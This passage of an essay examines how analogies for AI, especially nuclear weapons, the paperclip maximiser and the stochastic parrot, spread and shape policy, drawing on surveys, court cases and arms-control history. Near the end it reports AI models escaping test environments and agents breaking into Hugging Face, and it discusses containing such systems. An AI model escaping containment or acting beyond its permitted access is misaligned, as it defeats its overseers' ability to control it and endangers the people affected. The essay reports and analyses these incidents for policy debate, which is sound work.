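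Arnold warns at the top of the post that "all numbers are made up and/or sketchily sourced", but he had a real case in mind. Writers in effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible, had said that the movement was "talent constrained", meaning that it lacked people with specific skills. Many readers thought it needed talented people in general, and some applied for its jobs and were frustrated. These readers liked long articles, so a less interested public would presumably miss even more of a message's meaning. But we can't tell from one anecdote whether the limit is five words or fifty.

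Commenters on LessWrong found several counterexamples. Benquo described a religious group of about two million people who recite a 245-word creed twice a day and read an 80,000-word text aloud every year. Another commenter noted that Walmart coordinates 2.2 million people. Medical students digest millions of words because they have exams to pass and salaries to earn. Arnold replied that such groups rely on social pressure, training or hierarchy. When he worked in a supermarket, colleagues spent weeks teaching him the job. Years later, the words he still remembered were the company's four virtues: integrity, respect, teamwork and responsibility.

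By the end of the discussion, Arnold was defending the narrower claim that a nuanced message will probably not spread intact unless somebody makes a special effort to preserve it. This is much more plausible than a limit of five words, but it is hard to refute, because anyone who finds a long message that spread can usually find a special effort behind it. It still fits public debate about AI fairly well, because nobody can require the public to study loss of control and pass an exam on it.

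Reviewing his own post later, Arnold called it "vague poetry" and treated it as unfinished until someone worked out how many words people really get. Another reviewer, Daniel Filan, agreed with its core claim that people at the edge of an audience won't work to understand a speaker and can't ask her questions. But he found no justification for the post's number of words, and he did not think it was one of the forum's best posts of 2019.

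Filan also asked why a message couldn't improve as it spread, since people who think about it might correct its flaws. Arnold answered that most people forget parts of an idea or adapt it to suit themselves. The triclosan chains support him, at least for casual talk among people who know little about the subject. Participants added some information but lost far more, and they distorted much of what they passed on.

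Seven years after the original post, Arnold (2026) proposed working memory as the explanation in *You get about how many words exactly*. A message to an audience that isn't trying to listen has to fit into one moment of attention. Arnold treats a chunk, the unit of working memory, as more or less equal to a word. Filan had objected that a chunk can hold much more than one word, and for comparisons he seems to be right. The two words "nuclear weapons" form one chunk, while a single unfamiliar technical term may take several chunks to explain. The efficiency of a comparison therefore depends on how much the listener already knows about what AI is being compared to, which a word count doesn't measure.

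People also shorten a message to make room for their own point. In Arnold's example, someone says that "ML-based superintelligence would kill everyone" (ML is machine learning, the method behind current AI), and others reduce it to "AI will kill us" or "AI doom". The original claim was about a future system far more capable than people, but the short versions seem to be about AI in general. Someone who uses a chatbot every day without harm can reject "AI doom" because of that experience, even though it has little bearing on the original claim.

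A commenter on the follow-up describes the same thing happening to a song. A Polish songwriter adapted a Catalan protest song about overthrowing oppressors and added a warning that the liberators might become oppressors. Polish protesters then took up his song but largely ignored the warning, which frustrated him.

A speaker can also use her few words to persuade people to read more. Arnold's examples are clickbait headlines and the line "Read the Bible, it'll change your life". His own post, *You Get About Five Words*, has worked a little like this. A list of links to the post shows people still citing it in 2026, including in a discussion of "p(doom)", shorthand for someone's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe.

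### Long books, simple cues and informed votes

Some people seem to give AI more attention than Arnold's account of scarcity would suggest. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* was a bestseller, and podcast interviews with AI researchers often last more than two hours. Downs allowed for this. He gave four reasons why a rational person might become well informed: she enjoys it, expects a very close election, wants to influence other people's votes, or lobbies the government. Someone who listens to a long interview while cooking may also be giving up very little.

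Such audiences, though large for a book or a podcast, are a small share of the public. Even a book that sold half a million copies in the United States would reach only about one adult in 500. Its readers can still matter, because they include journalists and officials who explain AI to others. But they are as short of time as everyone else, so much of what they pass on will be brief.

A bigger problem for the argument is that ignorance might not matter much if shortcuts work well. In *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias* (1994), the political scientist Arthur Lupia studied Californians who voted on five complicated insurance reform proposals in the same election. Voters who knew little about the proposals but knew which ones the insurance industry supported voted much like well-informed voters, whereas those who lacked both kinds of knowledge voted differently.

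Larry Bartels found that shortcuts were generally less successful. For *Uninformed Votes* (1996), he used surveys from six US presidential elections to estimate how people would have voted if they had been as well informed as the best-informed people with similar social characteristics. Individuals' actual votes differed from these estimates by about ten percentage points on average, and only some of the errors cancelled out across the electorate. Incumbent presidents did almost five points better, and Democrats almost two points better, than they would have with fully informed voters. The estimates assume that better information would make people vote like similar people who already have it, which may not be true if the two groups differ in other ways.

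These results are compatible because Lupia studied one good cue in one unusual set of votes, while Bartels studied whatever cues people happened to have. *When Ignorance Isn't Bliss*, from a libertarian publisher, criticises shortcuts more strongly, arguing that they can't make up for voters' ignorance and sometimes make it worse. Lupia's result is hard to reconcile with the claim that shortcuts never work, but it does not show that any short cue is good enough.

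The cue in California worked because voters knew fairly well what the insurance industry wanted, so they could infer something about a proposal from the industry's support for it. "AI is like nuclear weapons" helps a voter much less with a particular bill, because she still has to decide whether AI resembles nuclear weapons in the way that matters for that bill. If she is deciding how to vote on safety audits, she may find it more useful to learn which companies oppose them. Bartels's result also implies a danger in shared comparisons. When people make different mistakes, some of them cancel out, but a popular comparison can lead millions of people to make the same mistake.

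### What brevity leaves open

Scarce attention gives speakers good reason to be brief, but they can be brief without using a comparison. The insurance industry's endorsement was a short cue, and the slogan "If anyone builds it, everyone dies" is six words long. A comparison has an advantage when the subject is new and people need some idea of how its parts fit together, which a slogan or an endorsement doesn't give them.

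Scarcity also can't explain which comparison people will choose. The Terminator, nuclear weapons and an ordinary consumer product all fit into a headline, but the first suggests a fictional danger, the second an arms treaty and the third a safety label. One of the LessWrong commenters thought that slogans of four words or fewer had helped Barack Obama and Donald Trump win the presidency, and that Hillary Clinton had lacked one. Arnold found that her team had considered 84 slogans before choosing "Stronger Together". He couldn't remember hearing it, though it is half as long as "Make America Great Again".

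## How did a few comparisons come to dominate?

Matthijs Maas's 2023 review for LawAI lists 55 analogies for AI, including an animal, a judge, an alien and a pollutant. Yet people arguing publicly about AI risk keep returning to a handful, such as nuclear weapons, the Terminator, a machine that makes paperclips, and a parrot. This impression comes from prominent speeches and documents, and Maas doesn't count how often people use each analogy.

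### What the 55 analogies cover

Maas sorts the analogies into five themes and notes what each tends to bring to a policymaker's attention. The table gives one example from each theme.

| Theme | Example | What it brings to attention |
|---|---|---|
| What AI is | Black box | Systems that nobody can explain or hold to account |
| How AI works | Stochastic parrot | Bias, mimicry and fundamental limits |
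| How people relate to AI | Animal | Who is liable for it, and whether it deserves protection |
| How people use AI | Nuclear weapons | Races between states, and the spread of the technology |
| What side effects AI has | Toxin | Damage to the quality of online information |

A metaphor can affect policy at five stages, according to Maas, starting with invention. Some scholars argue that thinking of an electric car as a "computer on wheels" helped keep engineers and investors interested after General Motors cancelled its electric model. In the Soviet Union, philosophers rejected the analogy between people and machines, and the Academy of Sciences didn't recognise the label "AI" until 1987. The second is research into a technology's effects, where a metaphor influences which disciplines take an interest. Likening software code to legal text, for example, encouraged lawyers to study it.

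At the third stage, a metaphor helps to put an issue on the political agenda or keep it off. Campaigners who emphasized gruesome injuries helped to win bans on blinding lasers and antipersonnel mines, but the same approach has done less for the campaign against "killer robots". At the fourth stage, a metaphor suggests which remedies policymakers should consider. If AI is a "product", product safety law seems to fit, although that law doesn't address risks that arise while a company is still developing a system. At the fifth stage, legislators and judges use the metaphor to decide which existing rules apply.

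Most of these examples are historical, and it is hard to tell whether the metaphor caused the policy. *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy*, the Regulatory Review's summary of Maas's work, gives the example of the US military, which called the internet "cyberspace" and so treated it as a domain of conflict like land or sea. In Maas's view, this helped justify the creation of US Cyber Command. But the military may have favored the term because it already wanted a role in that domain.

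Court cases are better evidence, because judges have to give their reasons. In 1991, a federal court in New York heard a claim against CompuServe, an early online service, over defamatory statements in a newsletter it carried. The judge ruled for CompuServe, comparing it to a library, bookshop or newsstand, which isn't responsible for a publication it has no reason to know is defamatory. In 1995, a New York state judge ruled that a rival service, Prodigy, was a publisher, like a newspaper, and could be liable to the brokerage Stratton Oakmont for anonymous posts that accused the firm of fraud. Prodigy had advertised its editorial control and likened itself to a newspaper.

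The two cases differed because Prodigy screened its users' posts and CompuServe didn't review the newsletter. But the screening counted against Prodigy only because the judge saw it as a kind of editing. Congress overturned the result in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online services from liability for what their users post. Maas expects a similar contest over chatbots. If courts liken a chatbot to a search engine, Section 230 may protect the company behind it to some extent. If they treat it as a creator of content, the company may be liable for everything the chatbot produces.

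### How AI came to be like nuclear weapons

On 2 August 2014, Elon Musk recommended Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* on Twitter and wrote that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes", an early and much-quoted version of the nuclear comparison. That October, he told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that AI was probably humanity's biggest existential threat, and that developing it was like "summoning the demon". By March 2018, he had dropped "potentially" and was calling AI "far more dangerous than nukes".

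Musk's remark carries over only one feature, the degree of danger, rather than a system of connected relations. Later in 2014, the computer scientist Stuart Russell made fuller use of nuclear history in an essay for the website Edge. In September 1933, the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms as "moonshine", and within a day Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Russell used this episode to argue that confident denials from experts are poor evidence that something won't happen.

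Two documents from May 2023 brought the nuclear comparison into policy. On 22 May, Sam Altman and two other leaders of OpenAI published *Governance of superintelligence*, which proposed "something like an IAEA for superintelligence efforts". Inspectors from the IAEA (International Atomic Energy Agency) check that countries don't divert nuclear material into weapons. OpenAI's version would inspect any AI project above a certain level of capability or computing power, require audits, and restrict how companies deploy their systems. The post named nuclear energy, rather than nuclear weapons, as the precedent. Within three weeks, António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said he favoured an AI agency inspired by the IAEA.

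On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a 22-word statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority "alongside other societal-scale ...". The signatories included Altman, the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the prominent researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They ranked AI with nuclear war as a problem worth attention but didn't claim that AI works like a bomb or needs the same treaties, so the statement isn't strictly an analogy. They also ranked AI with pandemics, but far fewer people now compare AI to a pandemic than to nuclear weapons.

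In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop AI that matches or exceeds people at every mental task. The Manhattan Project was the secret wartime effort to build the first atomic bomb. The commission used this history to argue that the United States should win the race to build such AI, whereas OpenAI's leaders had used nuclear history to argue for inspecting dangerous projects.

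US officials took up the second lesson in 2025. In February, Energy Secretary Chris Wright visited Oak Ridge National Laboratory, once a Manhattan Project site, and said the country was at the start of "Manhattan Project 2". In November, President Trump ordered the Genesis Mission, a programme of AI for science, and called it "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, drew a third lesson. *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), which he wrote with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argued that an American crash programme would provoke China. It proposed a form of deterrence modelled on the nuclear stand-off, in which states threaten to sabotage any rival's bid to dominate through AI.

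The nuclear comparison returned to the news in September 2026, after the break-in at Hugging Face and a series of warnings from AI company staff. According to The Straits Times' *‘Godfather of AI’ says humanity is ‘losing control’ of the technology*, Bengio told the news agency AFP that controlling AI was "an international challenge, a bit like nuclear weapons are an international challenge". He was comparing two diplomatic problems, and he qualified the comparison with "a bit". He did call for treaties, but AFP's opening sentence went further and reported him as saying that the world needs guardrails similar to nuclear arms controls. In Norway, the headline of Teknisk Ukeblad's *Professor med KI-advarsel* continued "Er som kjernefysiske våpen" ("is like nuclear weapons"). The article quotes his narrower claim about international challenges but leaves out "a bit". Someone who read only the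 headline would think that Bengio had compared the technology itself to nuclear weapons.

Trump preferred other comparisons that month. On 14 September, he phoned Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who was on stage at a conference and put him on speakerphone. Financial Express' *‘Fear plays into China’s hands’* (2026) reports that on the call Trump called data centres the "oil of the next 20, 25 years" and the warnings about AI a hoax. A week later, according to Townhall's *President Trump Says AI Will Be Bigger Than the Internet* (2026), he wrote that AI would be bigger than the Industrial Revolution or the internet, and likened people who fear it to people who had warned about global warming. This last comparison is between two groups of people, so a listener can accept it without learning anything about AI. It also doesn't conflict with his earlier use of the Manhattan Project,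 which conveyed urgency without mentioning the danger.

### How the paperclip maximiser changed its meaning

People have drawn different policies from the phrase "like nuclear weapons", but its wording has stayed the same. The paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment about a machine that turns the world into paperclips, has changed even more. Bostrom published it in a 2003 paper, *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, to show that high intelligence doesn't guarantee humane goals. A superintelligent system could have an arbitrary and pointless aim, such as making as many paperclips as possible, and would resist any attempt to change it.

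In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom told a different version of the story, in which an AI that manages a factory is given the goal of maximising paperclip production and converts first the Earth and then much of the universe into paperclips. Many readers took this as a warning about careless instructions, like the story of King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold. On that reading, the remedy is to tell machines more precisely what we want.

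Yudkowsky, who also used the paperclip example early on, has since said that he intended a different lesson. He meant that people might train a system for one purpose and find that it had acquired another, which could be as worthless to them as filling space with molecules shaped like paperclips. Better instructions wouldn't help, because the system would never have adopted the goal its makers gave it. LessWrong's wiki has renamed the idea the "squiggle maximizer" so that people don't picture literal paperclips, but the new name hasn't spread much outside the forum.

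By 2017, the story had also become a satire on business. Musk had told a version in which an AI that picks strawberries covers the world with strawberry fields. The science fiction writer Ted Chiang replied in an essay for BuzzFeed that technology companies already behaved this way, pursuing growth regardless of the harm to everyone else. That year, the game designer Frank Lantz released *Universal Paperclips*, a browser game in which the player acts as the AI and gradually uses up the universe.

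People now use the paperclip maximiser to talk about arbitrary goals, careless orders, training that goes wrong, or capitalism. These problems call for different remedies. A tax on monopolies, for example, would do little to fix a flaw in training. The meaning may have drifted partly because there are no facts to check it against. A historian can correct someone who misuses the history of arms control, but a thought experiment contains only the facts its teller includes. The image was also vivid enough for people to remember and repeat it with almost any argument attached.

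### Killer robots and parrots

The Terminator came out thirty years before Musk's tweet, and people now mention it even when the speaker they are discussing hasn't. For example, Trump's posts in September 2026 ridiculed the idea of robots marching to get rid of everyone. HotHardware's *Trump Roasts NVIDIA CEO On Stage, Says AI Doom Is A Hoax* supplied the comparison, calling this a "Terminator"-like scenario, but added that it wasn't the most direct concern.

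"Stochastic parrot" comes from the other side of the argument, from people who think AI companies exaggerate what their systems can do. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues coined it in a 2021 paper on the dangers of ever larger language models. They described such a model as stitching together sequences of words it has seen, based on probability and without reference to meaning. Much of the paper was about energy use, biased training data and the people these would harm. But people remember the title better than most of those arguments, and now use "stochastic parrot" mainly to claim that a chatbot understands nothing. The paper became famous before it was published because of a dispute with Google, after which Gebru left the company. In December 2022, Altman tweeted that he and his readers were stochastic parrots too. The American Dialect Society chose the phrase as its AI-related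 word of the year for 2023.

### Why popularity concentrates

Some of each success may be luck, even though these histories make it look as if it had a good explanation. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts tested how much luck matters. They set up a website where 14,341 people, mostly teenagers and young adults, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them, and download the ones they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands. The others were split into eight "worlds" and also saw how many times earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song. Every world started with zero downloads, so the researchers could watch the same songs compete eight times.

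When people could see what others had chosen, popular songs became more popular and unpopular ones less so. The effect was stronger in a second experiment, which listed the songs in order of popularity instead of scattering them across the screen. The winners also varied from world to world. One song, "Lockdown", came 26th among people who chose independently, but first in one world and 40th in another. Quality still mattered, since the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but those in between could rank almost anywhere.

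Salganik and Watts later showed some participants a reversed ranking, in which the least popular songs appeared to be the most popular. For most songs the false popularity became real, but the very best songs gradually recovered, and people downloaded less music overall. A good comparison that starts badly might therefore catch up, but an average one could stay ahead for years because somebody famous used it first.

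Weng, Flammini and colleagues showed in *Competition among memes in a world with limited attention* (2012) that a few items can become far more popular than the rest even when all are equally interesting. In their computer model of a social network, users see only a limited number of recent posts. At each step, a user either posts something new or passes on something already seen. A few items spread very widely while most vanish, in a pattern similar to that of real hashtags in about 120 million retweets. In the model, limited attention and the structure of the network are enough to produce this pattern, but the content of real hashtags may also have affected how far they spread.

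A simpler calculation shows roughly how much copying alone could concentrate mentions among 55 comparisons. Suppose that each starts with one mention, and that every new speaker repeats a mention picked at random from all those so far. A comparison with two mentions is then twice as likely to be repeated as a comparison with one. In the long run, the most popular comparison gets about 8% of all mentions on average, and the top five get about 30%. With equal shares, those figures would be 2% and 9%. So random copying produces favourites, but it wouldn't make a handful completely dominant. The calculation ignores that real comparisons started at different times and came from speakers with very different audiences.

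### Causes particular to AI

Nobody has run the music experiment with analogies for AI, so the role of copying and luck has to be inferred from evidence about songs and hashtags. Three other causes are more specific to AI, and the evidence for them is a set of examples.

One reason is that the people who make comparisons about AI are unusually quotable. The 2023 statement contained no argument, and it made news because of who had signed it. On a Sunday in the autumn of 2026, Wang, by then Meta's chief AI officer, posted that "superintelligence is arriving". Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari called for a pause in advanced AI development the same day, asking how many more engineers and scientists had to issue warnings. The episode shows how fast a leader's words travel, which suggests that a comparison in such a post would also have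 spread quickly. It doesn't show which comparison leaders favour, because Wang's post didn't mention nuclear weapons.

Journalists' habits may also help a few comparisons dominate. A reporter has to condense a long interview into one opening sentence, and an editor has to shorten that sentence to a headline. Bengio's remark about international challenges became firmer at each step. This is one case, and only a study of many interviews could show how often journalists strengthen comparisons and how often they soften or omit them.

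The third cause is that some comparisons come with ready-made policies. People who compare AI to nuclear weapons can propose an inspection agency, a treaty or a Manhattan Project. Maas points out that proposals to model an AI body on the IAEA, or on CERN, the European physics laboratory, imply an analogy between AI and whatever the original body deals with. The comparison can therefore spread through such proposals even when nobody says "AI is like a bomb". Both people who want to restrain AI and people who want to win a race can use the nuclear comparison. This may be the best explanation for why it outlasted the comparison with pandemics. Pandemics also have treaties and an international agency, but the World Health Organization cannot inspect a laboratory against a country's will, and pandemics have no famous equivalent of the nuclear arms race.

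A ready-made policy can't explain every success. The paperclip maximiser suggests no institution at all, and neither does the parrot.

### What the public compares AI to

The comparisons that recur in policy documents aren't the ones most people use. Between May 2023 and August 2024, Cheng and colleagues asked 12,933 Americans on the survey website Prolific for the best metaphor for how AI works. Participants completed the sentence "AI is like … because …". The researchers disabled copying and pasting, and removed 276 answers that looked as if ChatGPT had written them. The final set contained 11,790 answers. Software grouped these by meaning into 50 clusters, which the researchers merged by hand into 20 "dominant metaphors".

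The most common comparisons were to a tool and a brain (10% each), followed by a search engine (9%), an assistant (8%) and a robot (8%). The robot group includes the Terminator. Nuclear weapons are not among the 20 groups, though the list includes groups as small as "thief" (0.5%). The five biggest groups contain about 45% of the answers, but each covers many different comparisons, so no single comparison dominates among the public. However, people were asked how AI works, which gave them little reason to mention a bomb. A question about how dangerous AI is might have produced more such answers.

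The public's metaphors also changed over the period. The share that made AI seem human rose by 34%. On average, the language became 41% warmer but conveyed 8% less competence. Comparisons to teachers, friends and assistants became more common, while those to computers and search engines became less common. These trends are based on 12 monthly samples of different people and end in August 2024, before the events of 2026. People who described AI as a brain or a god tended to trust it more, and those who called it a thief tended to trust it less. Adding the 20 metaphors to a statistical model that already included age, gender, ethnicity and use of AI explained only another 3% of the variation in trust. The survey also can't show whether people's metaphors influenced their trust or the reverse.

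UK Compass' *What the UK public thinks about AI* (2026) compares how the British public and the people who make or influence policy describe AI. In December 2025, the researchers asked 2,911 adults how they would explain AI to a friend who knew little about it, including what it might mean for everyone. They coded the answers into 50 types of figurative language, then applied the same scheme to parliamentary debates, executives' statements, industry testimony, advocacy and academic writing.

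| AI as | Public | Policymakers and other elites |
|---|---|---|
| A body, brain or mind | 23.8% | 5% |
| A machine | 21.9% | 8% |
| A matter of power and status | About 8% | None |
| A journey | 2.3% | About 19% |
| A race | Almost none | About 6% |

Another 10.8% of the public's answers were mythical, a category that covers science fiction and includes the reply "You're playing with fire. Terminator." A further 8.2% called AI fake or unreal. That view was much more common among people 55 and over (14.9%) than among those aged 18 to 24 (4.1%). War metaphors, which might include comparisons to nuclear weapons, made up 2.3%.

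UK Compass concludes that politicians describe AI with metaphors the public doesn't use. The gap is wide, but its size is uncertain because the elite sample contains only 465 metaphors, and the researchers themselves call the comparison "directional". They also coded some phrases generously, counting "a tool that has been fed lots and lots of information" as an animal metaphor, though people often talk of feeding data to a computer without thinking of animals. "A path forward", an example of the most common elite metaphor, is just as conventional. That may be why this metaphor attracts so little argument, while people notice and dispute rarer ones, such as comparisons to nuclear weapons.

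The two groups were also doing different things. The public were explaining what AI is, whereas most of the elite material is about what to do with it, and people tend to describe plans of any kind as journeys. A minister explaining AI to a friend might well compare it to a brain.

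## What does each leading comparison imply, and where does it fail?

A comparison can be sound for one policy and misleading for another. If a minister argues for international inspections because AI is like nuclear weapons, the two must be alike in whatever the inspectors would inspect, but they can differ in other ways.

### The nuclear comparison, feature by feature

| Feature of nuclear weapons | Does AI share it? | A policy that depends on it |
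|---|---|---|
| Traceable material | Partly: advanced chips are physical and few firms make them, but data and software leave little trace | Limits on who may buy chips |
| State ownership | No: private companies build most advanced AI | Treaties that bind only governments |
| A narrow range of uses | No: almost every industry can use AI | Keeping the technology from most countries |
| Difficulty of copying | No: anyone who has a trained model's files can copy them | Limits on how many countries or firms have it |
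| Detectability | Partly: a large data centre is visible, but the work inside it is not | Inspections by an "IAEA for AI" |
| A visible catastrophe | Not so far | Strict rules that need lasting public support |

Nuclear weapons need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are scarce, hard to make and radioactive. The IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, which gives its inspectors a definite quantity to track. The closest equivalent for AI is the advanced chip, since training a leading model takes enormous numbers of them. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes several proposals based on this similarity. Under one of them, O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", countries would regulate their own AI developers, share the benefits of AI, and withhold chips from states that stayed out. The name comes from Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's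 1953 plan to share civilian nuclear technology with countries that gave up the bomb.

But chips don't give off radiation, so smugglers can hide them more easily than plutonium. Someone who steals a trained model also needs far fewer chips to run it than its makers needed to train it. Chip controls can therefore slow a country that wants to train its own model, but they do much less to hinder one that has obtained somebody else's.

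Governments built the first nuclear weapons and still own all of them, whereas companies own the most advanced AI. Ivo Daalder, a former US ambassador to NATO, sees this difference as a reason to change the rules. In *We Don't Let Companies Own Nuclear Weapons. Why AI?*, he points out that the head of Anthropic has written that the most powerful systems may soon resemble weaponisable nuclear material. Daalder argues that if AI's own makers think it is that dangerous, governments should control it as they control nuclear technology. The argument works only if the dangers are comparable, and a chief executive's fear isn't enough to show that they are.

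Governments might also be unable to exercise such control. Klyman and Piliero, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), note that tens of firms and countries develop AI, and they recommend norms for responsible behaviour instead of trying to lock the technology down. How much this matters depends on the kind of AI. Ferguson (2026), in *AI Is the Most Dangerous Arms Race in History*, counts around five leading American companies. A government could far more easily supervise five companies than everyone who adapts a published model.

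The nuclear comparison fits AI's range of uses less well. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that AI is too general for nuclear policy to fit, and that the comparison draws attention to weapons and away from economic benefits. Nuclear technology has civilian uses too, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) lets countries build reactors if they give up weapons. Inspectors can enforce that bargain because reactor fuel usually contains 3–5% uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction, while bomb material contains about 90%. No such measurement can distinguish a model that designs medicines from one that designs poisons, because the same model may do both. Hickey, in one of the works Hatz reviewed, therefore wants engineers to make permitted and restricted AI systems easier to tell apart.

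The nuclear comparison is weakest on how the technology spreads, because anyone who copies a model's files has the model, while a country that steals a bomb design still has to make the plutonium. Digi24's *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA*, a Romanian account of a September 2026 article in the magazine Foreign Affairs, notes that people can also transfer AI models and adapt them. Some companies publish the files on purpose, and nobody can recall them afterwards. Controls on AI therefore have to work before a company releases or loses a model, because there is no equivalent of dismantling a warhead.

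Inspections depend on whether anyone can detect cheating. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) begins its warnings for AI with the nuclear test-ban talks of early 1963, when the difference between the United States and the Soviet Union came down to how many on-site inspections to allow each year. Washington wanted seven and Moscow offered three. They gave up on a complete ban, and the treaty they signed that August still allowed underground tests, which were the hardest to detect from abroad.

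An AI treaty might likewise end up covering only what its members can check. Baker, whose study of nuclear verification Hatz summarises, is more hopeful. He thinks verification could become about as manageable as it was in nuclear arms control if inspectors concentrate on chips and engineers develop the methods early. Inspectors would then know roughly how much computing a country does, though not necessarily what it is for.

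The last row is about politics. Minval Politika's Russian translation of the *Foreign Affairs* article that Digi24 summarised explains why the absence of an AI Hiroshima matters. AI models have escaped from tests at several companies, but these incidents are remote from most people's lives and have not caused widespread damage. According to the article, they are therefore unlikely to create enough political pressure for lasting oversight. But nuclear history suggests that even a catastrophe may not be enough. The NPT came into force in 1970, 25 years after Hiroshima, and by then five countries had tested nuclear weapons.

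### What the nuclear comparison can still do

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for governing AI from nuclear history, and found that the comparison can be useful in three ways even where the two technologies differ. She thinks critics who list differences like these, as they often do, are too quick to conclude that nuclear history is a poor guide to AI.

The comparison with nuclear rivalry can supply concepts, because Cold War strategists developed detailed theories of deterrence and arms races. These theories help analysts say exactly how a rivalry over AI is different. Stafford and colleagues, for example, combined a model of nuclear rivalry with models of companies racing for a patent. They found that investment in safety can increase the overall risk, because it encourages competitors to deploy less mature systems sooner.

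The nuclear comparison can supply warnings. In 1946, the United States presented the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that rivals will also reject AI agreements that lock in one country's lead. Ord draws a second warning from the Soviet spies in the Manhattan Project. He argues that the key ideas behind very powerful AI would leak even under wartime secrecy, so rivals would be close behind. That would leave little time for safety work, most of which some people propose leaving until just before someone builds such AI.

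The nuclear comparison can also make people more willing to discuss bold policies. After World War II, influential Americans seriously considered handing atomic energy to an international body. A similar proposal for AI chips may be unwise, but nobody can dismiss it as something no government would contemplate.

This is a good defence of the comparison as scholars use it, because they explain how the two cases correspond and look for where the comparison fails. It's a weaker defence of "AI is like nuclear weapons" as a line in a speech, whose audience may never have heard of the Baruch Plan. Hatz's selection also favours her conclusion, because she looked for works that made recommendations about AI and engaged closely with a nuclear case. People who thought the comparison useless were therefore less likely to appear. A precedent can also make a bad policy respectable. The Manhattan Project,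 for example, is a precedent for a secret crash programme.

In September 2026, Bloomberg Opinion columnist Andreas Kluth defended nuclear comparisons for a wider audience in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*. He began with the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, who in 1953 likened the United States and the Soviet Union to two scorpions in a bottle, each able to kill the other but only by risking its own life. Kluth then applied three situations from game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choices, to companies or countries developing AI. The table shows each player's best choice if both can either race ahead or slow down.

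| Game | Best choice if the rival slows down | Best choice if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Race | Race |
| Chicken | Race | Slow down |
| Stag Hunt | Slow down | Race |

These games call for different policies. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gains by cheating, so an agreement needs penalties. In a Stag Hunt, each player would rather slow down if the other does, so reliable inspections might be enough. In Chicken, each player hopes the other will give way, and disaster happens if neither does.

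Kluth thinks AI today looks most like Chicken. He borrows an image from the nuclear strategist Thomas Schelling, in which two enemies holding matches stand in a room full of petrol. Neither would strike one on purpose, but either could start a fire by accident. Kluth hopes that the United States and China can turn their rivalry into a Stag Hunt, with the benefits of AI as the stag.

Kluth's metaphors describe the rivals more than the technology, so they can be apt even though a chip isn't much like plutonium. But to use them, we have to assume we know what the rivals want. A government that thinks AI is ordinary software, or that expects to win safely, isn't playing Chicken. Kluth also says that the metaphors stop working if AI systems start to make choices of their own, because the scorpions and drivers stand for people making choices about a technology, and AI systems may not share the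 human instinct to avoid a catastrophe.

### What the nuclear comparison gets wrong

Rebecca Gibbons, writing in War on the Rocks that month, uses the comparison mainly to show how few controls there are on AI. An American president can order a nuclear strike alone, and the head of an AI company can decide almost alone to release a model that might later help someone make a biological weapon. But voters choose the president, Congress can impeach her, and officers can refuse an illegal order, whereas the head of an AI company is unelected and answers to investors.

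Gibbons finds another contrast in "surety", the US military's term for keeping weapons safe, secure and under control. Armies guard nuclear weapons and try to make unauthorised use impossible, whereas AI companies make money by giving as many people as possible access to their models. The agents that broke into Hugging Face also escaped a test environment that OpenAI had built to contain them. Gibbons concludes that surety will be harder for AI than for nuclear weapons. She wants stricter test environments, delays before companies release more capable models, and regulation that covers every developer.

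The article in Foreign Affairs disputes how well nuclear governance worked, rather than how closely AI resembles nuclear weapons. People who want a nuclear model for AI usually assume that it worked. In 1963, President Kennedy predicted that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons within a decade, and today nine do. But according to the Minval Politika translation, treaties and inspectors deserve only part of the credit. South Korea and Taiwan stopped their weapons programmes under heavy American pressure, and Israel bombed those of Iraq and Syria. Sweden and Switzerland gave theirs up because of the cost, while Argentina and Brazil turned to regional cooperation after becoming democracies. India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan were determined to have the bomb and got it.

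The article is just as doubtful about the 81 years without a nuclear war. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a Soviet submarine nearly fired a nuclear torpedo at American ships. If the risk of nuclear war had been 1% in each of the 81 years, the chance of avoiding one throughout would be 0.99⁸¹, or about 44%. At 2% a year, it would still be 19%. So the record is compatible with good management, but also with a dangerous system and a fair amount of luck.

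This history is a strong objection to copying the IAEA and expecting that to be enough, but a weaker one to using nuclear history at all. The article's own lesson, that inspectors need powerful states behind them, comes from that history. Hatz defends this cautionary use of the comparison. In *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) conclude from the same decades that governing AI at home is more urgent than designing international frameworks.

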